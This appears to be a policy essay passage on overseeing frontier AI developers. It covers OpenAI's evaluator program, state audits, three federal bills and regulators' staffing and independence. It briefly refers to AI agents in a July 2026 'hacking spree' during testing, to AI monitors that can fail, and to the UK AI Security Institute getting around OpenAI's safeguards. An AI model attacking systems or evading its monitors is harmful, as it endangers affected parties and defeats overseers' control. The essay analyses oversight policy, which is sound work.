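Many safety researchers think the program falls well short of Altman's promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. OpenAI had also fired three safety employees, one of whom had been the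 technical contact for the investigators of the July attack. The three later said they feared the company was backing away from its promise.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Its evaluators may also ask to speak to more employees. Mowshowitz thinks people should be glad that OpenAI chose credible evaluators when nobody was forcing it to, but he agrees that it has not kept Altman's promise.

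He is also wary of Goodfire's role, which looks to him like contract work for OpenAI. He cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Evaluators have a reason to be lenient if they hope a developer will invite them back or buy their company.

### Compulsory audits and the federal bills

Illinois will replace part of this goodwill with a legal duty when its annual audits begin in 2028. If such an audit had covered OpenAI before July 2026, the auditor would have had to check whether OpenAI had put the promised monitoring in place, but not whether that monitoring was enough. California is now raising a similar question in court about whether the monitoring was in place.

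An audit can also miss things. Ernst & Young approved Lehman Brothers' accounts while Lehman was using Repo 105 transactions to hide tens of billions of dollars of assets. An auditor who visits once a year may miss a problem that develops in six weeks. A company also normally chooses and pays its own auditor, so Illinois's ban on fees that depend on the audit's result doesn't remove the auditor's wish to keep the client.

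Three proposals in Congress would go further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, and none had become law by 4 December.

The proposals differ in when officials would step in. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. This requirement could stop a dangerous release, but not an attack during testing like the one in July. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, is closer to bank supervision because it would place government evaluators inside the companies, where they might have seen the message board in May. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. But most of its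 measures would not take effect for 18 months.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards, so its regulator could block a model it considered dangerous without measuring the model against a fixed standard. That would leave room for judgment in a fast-changing field, but also for lawsuits and political pressure. Bank examiners had an easier task in 2009 because they could tell a bank exactly how much more capital it needed.

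### What officials lack

California's officials have useful powers, but most apply after something has gone wrong. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services receive reports but gives it no right to inspect the companies that send them. The attorney general can investigate only after suspecting a violation, and companies may contest demands for documents.

Attorneys general have an unusual source of influence over OpenAI. When the company restructured, they obtained commitments on safety, and its non-profit parent kept control over safety decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, sees early signs that the non-profit is not supervising the company closely enough. The attorneys general could press the non-profit to supervise it more closely, but they have no similar agreement with other developers.

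A shortage of staff should be easier to fix. The 2009 stress test used about eight officials per bank. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* counts roughly five frontier developers, so the same ratio would require about 40 officials. This estimate is rough, because bank examiners already had common accounting rules and years of records, while AI examiners would have to design many of their own tests. The paper also suggests that, with so few companies to examine, the government could work faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors.

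Finding people with the right skills is harder. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR has told Congress that many developers mainly use other AI systems to watch the models they test, or rely on written instructions to restrain them. An official checking that kind of monitoring has to understand how it can fail. The UK AI Security Institute, which quickly got around OpenAI's safeguards, shows that a government can hire people with these skills.

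The small number of experts also threatens independence. Besides the writer who joined Anthropic, an adviser on the Carnegie report by Singer and colleagues has since moved to OpenAI. Mission Local reports that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI have given hundreds of thousands of dollars to support Senator Wiener's run for Congress. None of this shows that anyone has changed their views, and Wiener has called for slower AI development. But an examiner who may want a job at a developer, or an official whose campaign benefits from its employees' support, has something to lose by criticizing that developer.

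Publishing officials' findings would also let the public check the officials. At a minimum, the state could publish how many incidents each developer has reported and whether the developer has fixed them, without describing how an attack worked. All three state laws instead require anonymous totals. Under those rules, an official could know for months that a developer's safeguards were failing, as Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors knew about the bank's weaknesses, and nobody outside would know to ask what the official had done about it.
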